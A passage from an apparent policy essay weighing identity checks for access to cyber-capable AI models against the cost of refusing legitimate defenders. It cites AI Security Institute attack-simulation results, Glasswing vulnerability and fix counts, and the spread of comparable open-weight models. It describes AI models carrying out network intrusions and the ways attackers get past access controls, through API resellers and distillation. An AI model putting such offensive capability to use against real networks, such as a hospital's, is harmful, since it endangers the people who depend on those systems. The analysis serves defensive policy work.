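Banks have done this for years and call it de-risking. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay US authorities almost $9 billion for breaking sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Penalties of that size encouraged other banks to drop whole countries or types of business. Barclays had already decided in 2013 to close the account of Dahabshiil, a company many Somalis abroad used to send money home. A London court temporarily ordered the bank to keep the account open, which gave the company time to make other arrangements.

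The Substack writer okhodjaev draws a similar comparison with banks in Central Asia, which have faced extra scrutiny largely because of sanctions on a neighbouring country. The writer sees no sign that Washington plans to restrict the region's access to AI. But the incentives are similar, since US export law can penalise an operator for an honest mistake, while a hospital that the operator refuses usually has no claim against it.

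A clear standard for adequate checks would reduce the pressure on operators to refuse users. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those who might train dangerous AI models, but okhodjaev found no final rule. If regulators protected companies that had followed such a standard, an operator could admit a clinic in Tashkent without risking a huge penalty because the clinic told a lie the operator couldn't detect. Just Security likewise argues that demanding zero failures is unrealistic and that regulators should concentrate on the most sensitive technologies.

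### What the tests of Mythos Preview found

The case for keeping a model from attackers is strongest when the model can do something attackers can't already do. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, provides the best early evidence. The institute gave the model short puzzles that each required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model had solved any puzzle at that level before April 2025.

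Mythos Preview completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems leading to that equipment.

A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

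The April tests made the attacker's job easier than it often is. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. That is still worrying for a small hospital, whose network may be weakly defended.

Later models have gone further. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 1 December that two AI models had solved the institute's hardest simulation, in which the designers had planted no flaw. An operator that wants to limit access to the most dangerous abilities therefore has to keep updating which models it restricts.

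### What defenders found and fixed

Organisations with early access through Project Glasswing found more than 100,000 software flaws between April and July, according to BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, which summarises a Reuters report. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it, and there is much less evidence about repairs.

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counted 37,966 findings in the ledger on 2 November. Anthropic had made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed. Over the previous two months it had added almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

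Some of the reports were also of little use to the people who received them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor flaws. The other nine were awaiting assessment.

The count of 217 understates the project's results. Cornelißen notes in *Glasswing* (2026) that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Those repairs may be the project's largest benefit, but outsiders cannot measure them.

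VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but attackers would also have exploited few of the flaws if defenders had repaired them before attackers found them. Comparing these flaws with similar ones that nobody reported early would help show which explanation is right.

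Human review is the main bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand.

There are signs of wider repair work. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) mentions outages in the United States that seem partly due to widespread patching of flaws found by AI.

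### How long the head start lasted

The first Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview in April. By the start of October, a little under six months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could do some of the same work.

The first partners to receive Mythos 5 had a similar head start. Anthropic gave them the model in June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the two models performed about equally on three new simulations with stronger security. Neither completed the institute's hardest simulation.

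Moonshot had caught up quickly. In a British and American test in July, its earlier model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The tests differ, so the scores do not show exactly how much Moonshot improved.

Organisations admitted later had less time. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, about two months before the Kimi weights came out. The Portuguese hospital was refused throughout and had no head start. CEPS argues more generally that the delay helps only if access reaches beyond companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. Other organisations get some of the benefit through software updates, but only if they install them.

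### How attackers get their models

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using software that was designed for authorised security tests and directs an AI model through an attack. They combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

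An identity check by an American operator can't stop someone who runs an open model on their own computer. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that many attackers use older open models. In one case, an attacker gave a model only basic instructions for attacking a healthcare organisation in Argentina, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw. The same attack could have happened even if Anthropic had never released Mythos to anyone.

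When access is resold, the operator may have checked the person who opened the account but not know who uses it now. Hurel and colleagues list stolen logins and access that outlasts its purpose among the risks of admitting outside evaluators, and both risks also apply to ordinary customers. Operators can respond with hardware keys, expiry dates and monitoring, but a more detailed passport check would add little. The NCSC's warning doesn't show that resellers have been offering gated models.

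The end of the head start may not have caused the rise in attacks, although the rise began at about the time stronger open models appeared. Many attackers were using older models, and the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Good basic security could have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

A company can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities through distillation. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters later reported that one US official saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

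Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. This is unproven, but ordinary customers could use both models, so stricter controls on who could use Mythos would not have prevented such distillation. Ownership checks and limits on unusually heavy use of ordinary models would address this risk more directly.

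### Findings that would favour a narrow gate, a wide one or none

In the original example, the check refuses about 10 legitimate applicants for every attacker it stops. If four out of five of those attackers could do just as well with an open model, the check would hinder only 198 of them, and would wrongly refuse about 50 legitimate applicants for each one. Some of the refused defenders could use the open model too, though a small clinic may find it harder to run than an organised criminal gang would.

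Limiting a model to a few approved users makes most sense when the model is well ahead of anything attackers can get and a few suppliers can fix most of the software at risk. Mythos Preview met the first condition in April. Outsiders would need to know how quickly Glasswing partners fixed their own products, and how many customers installed the fixes before comparable models spread, to judge whether it met the second.

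Approving more users would be better if defenders mainly need help with known weaknesses in their own networks, as the NCSC's account suggests, and if operators can catch misuse by watching what users do. Operators could provide evidence by publishing how many approved accounts they later close for misuse, broken down by tier and type of check. These figures would not show the whole threat. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that Anthropic sees misuse only of its own models, and the most capable attackers may choose other models for that reason.

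Checking users serves little purpose once anyone can download an equally capable model. Under US export rules, the Commerce Department can already relax a control for this reason when foreign suppliers offer something comparable. Kimi K3.1 Pro weakens the case for restricting Mythos 5, although the two models' similar results on three simulations don't prove that they are equal at everything. It matters much less for the newer models that Anthropic and OpenAI still restrict.

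Operators could also measure their mistakes directly. They could take a random sample of applicants who narrowly failed, admit them to a lower tier under close monitoring, and compare their behaviour with that of applicants who narrowly passed. If the two groups behaved equally well, the operator could relax that part of the check.
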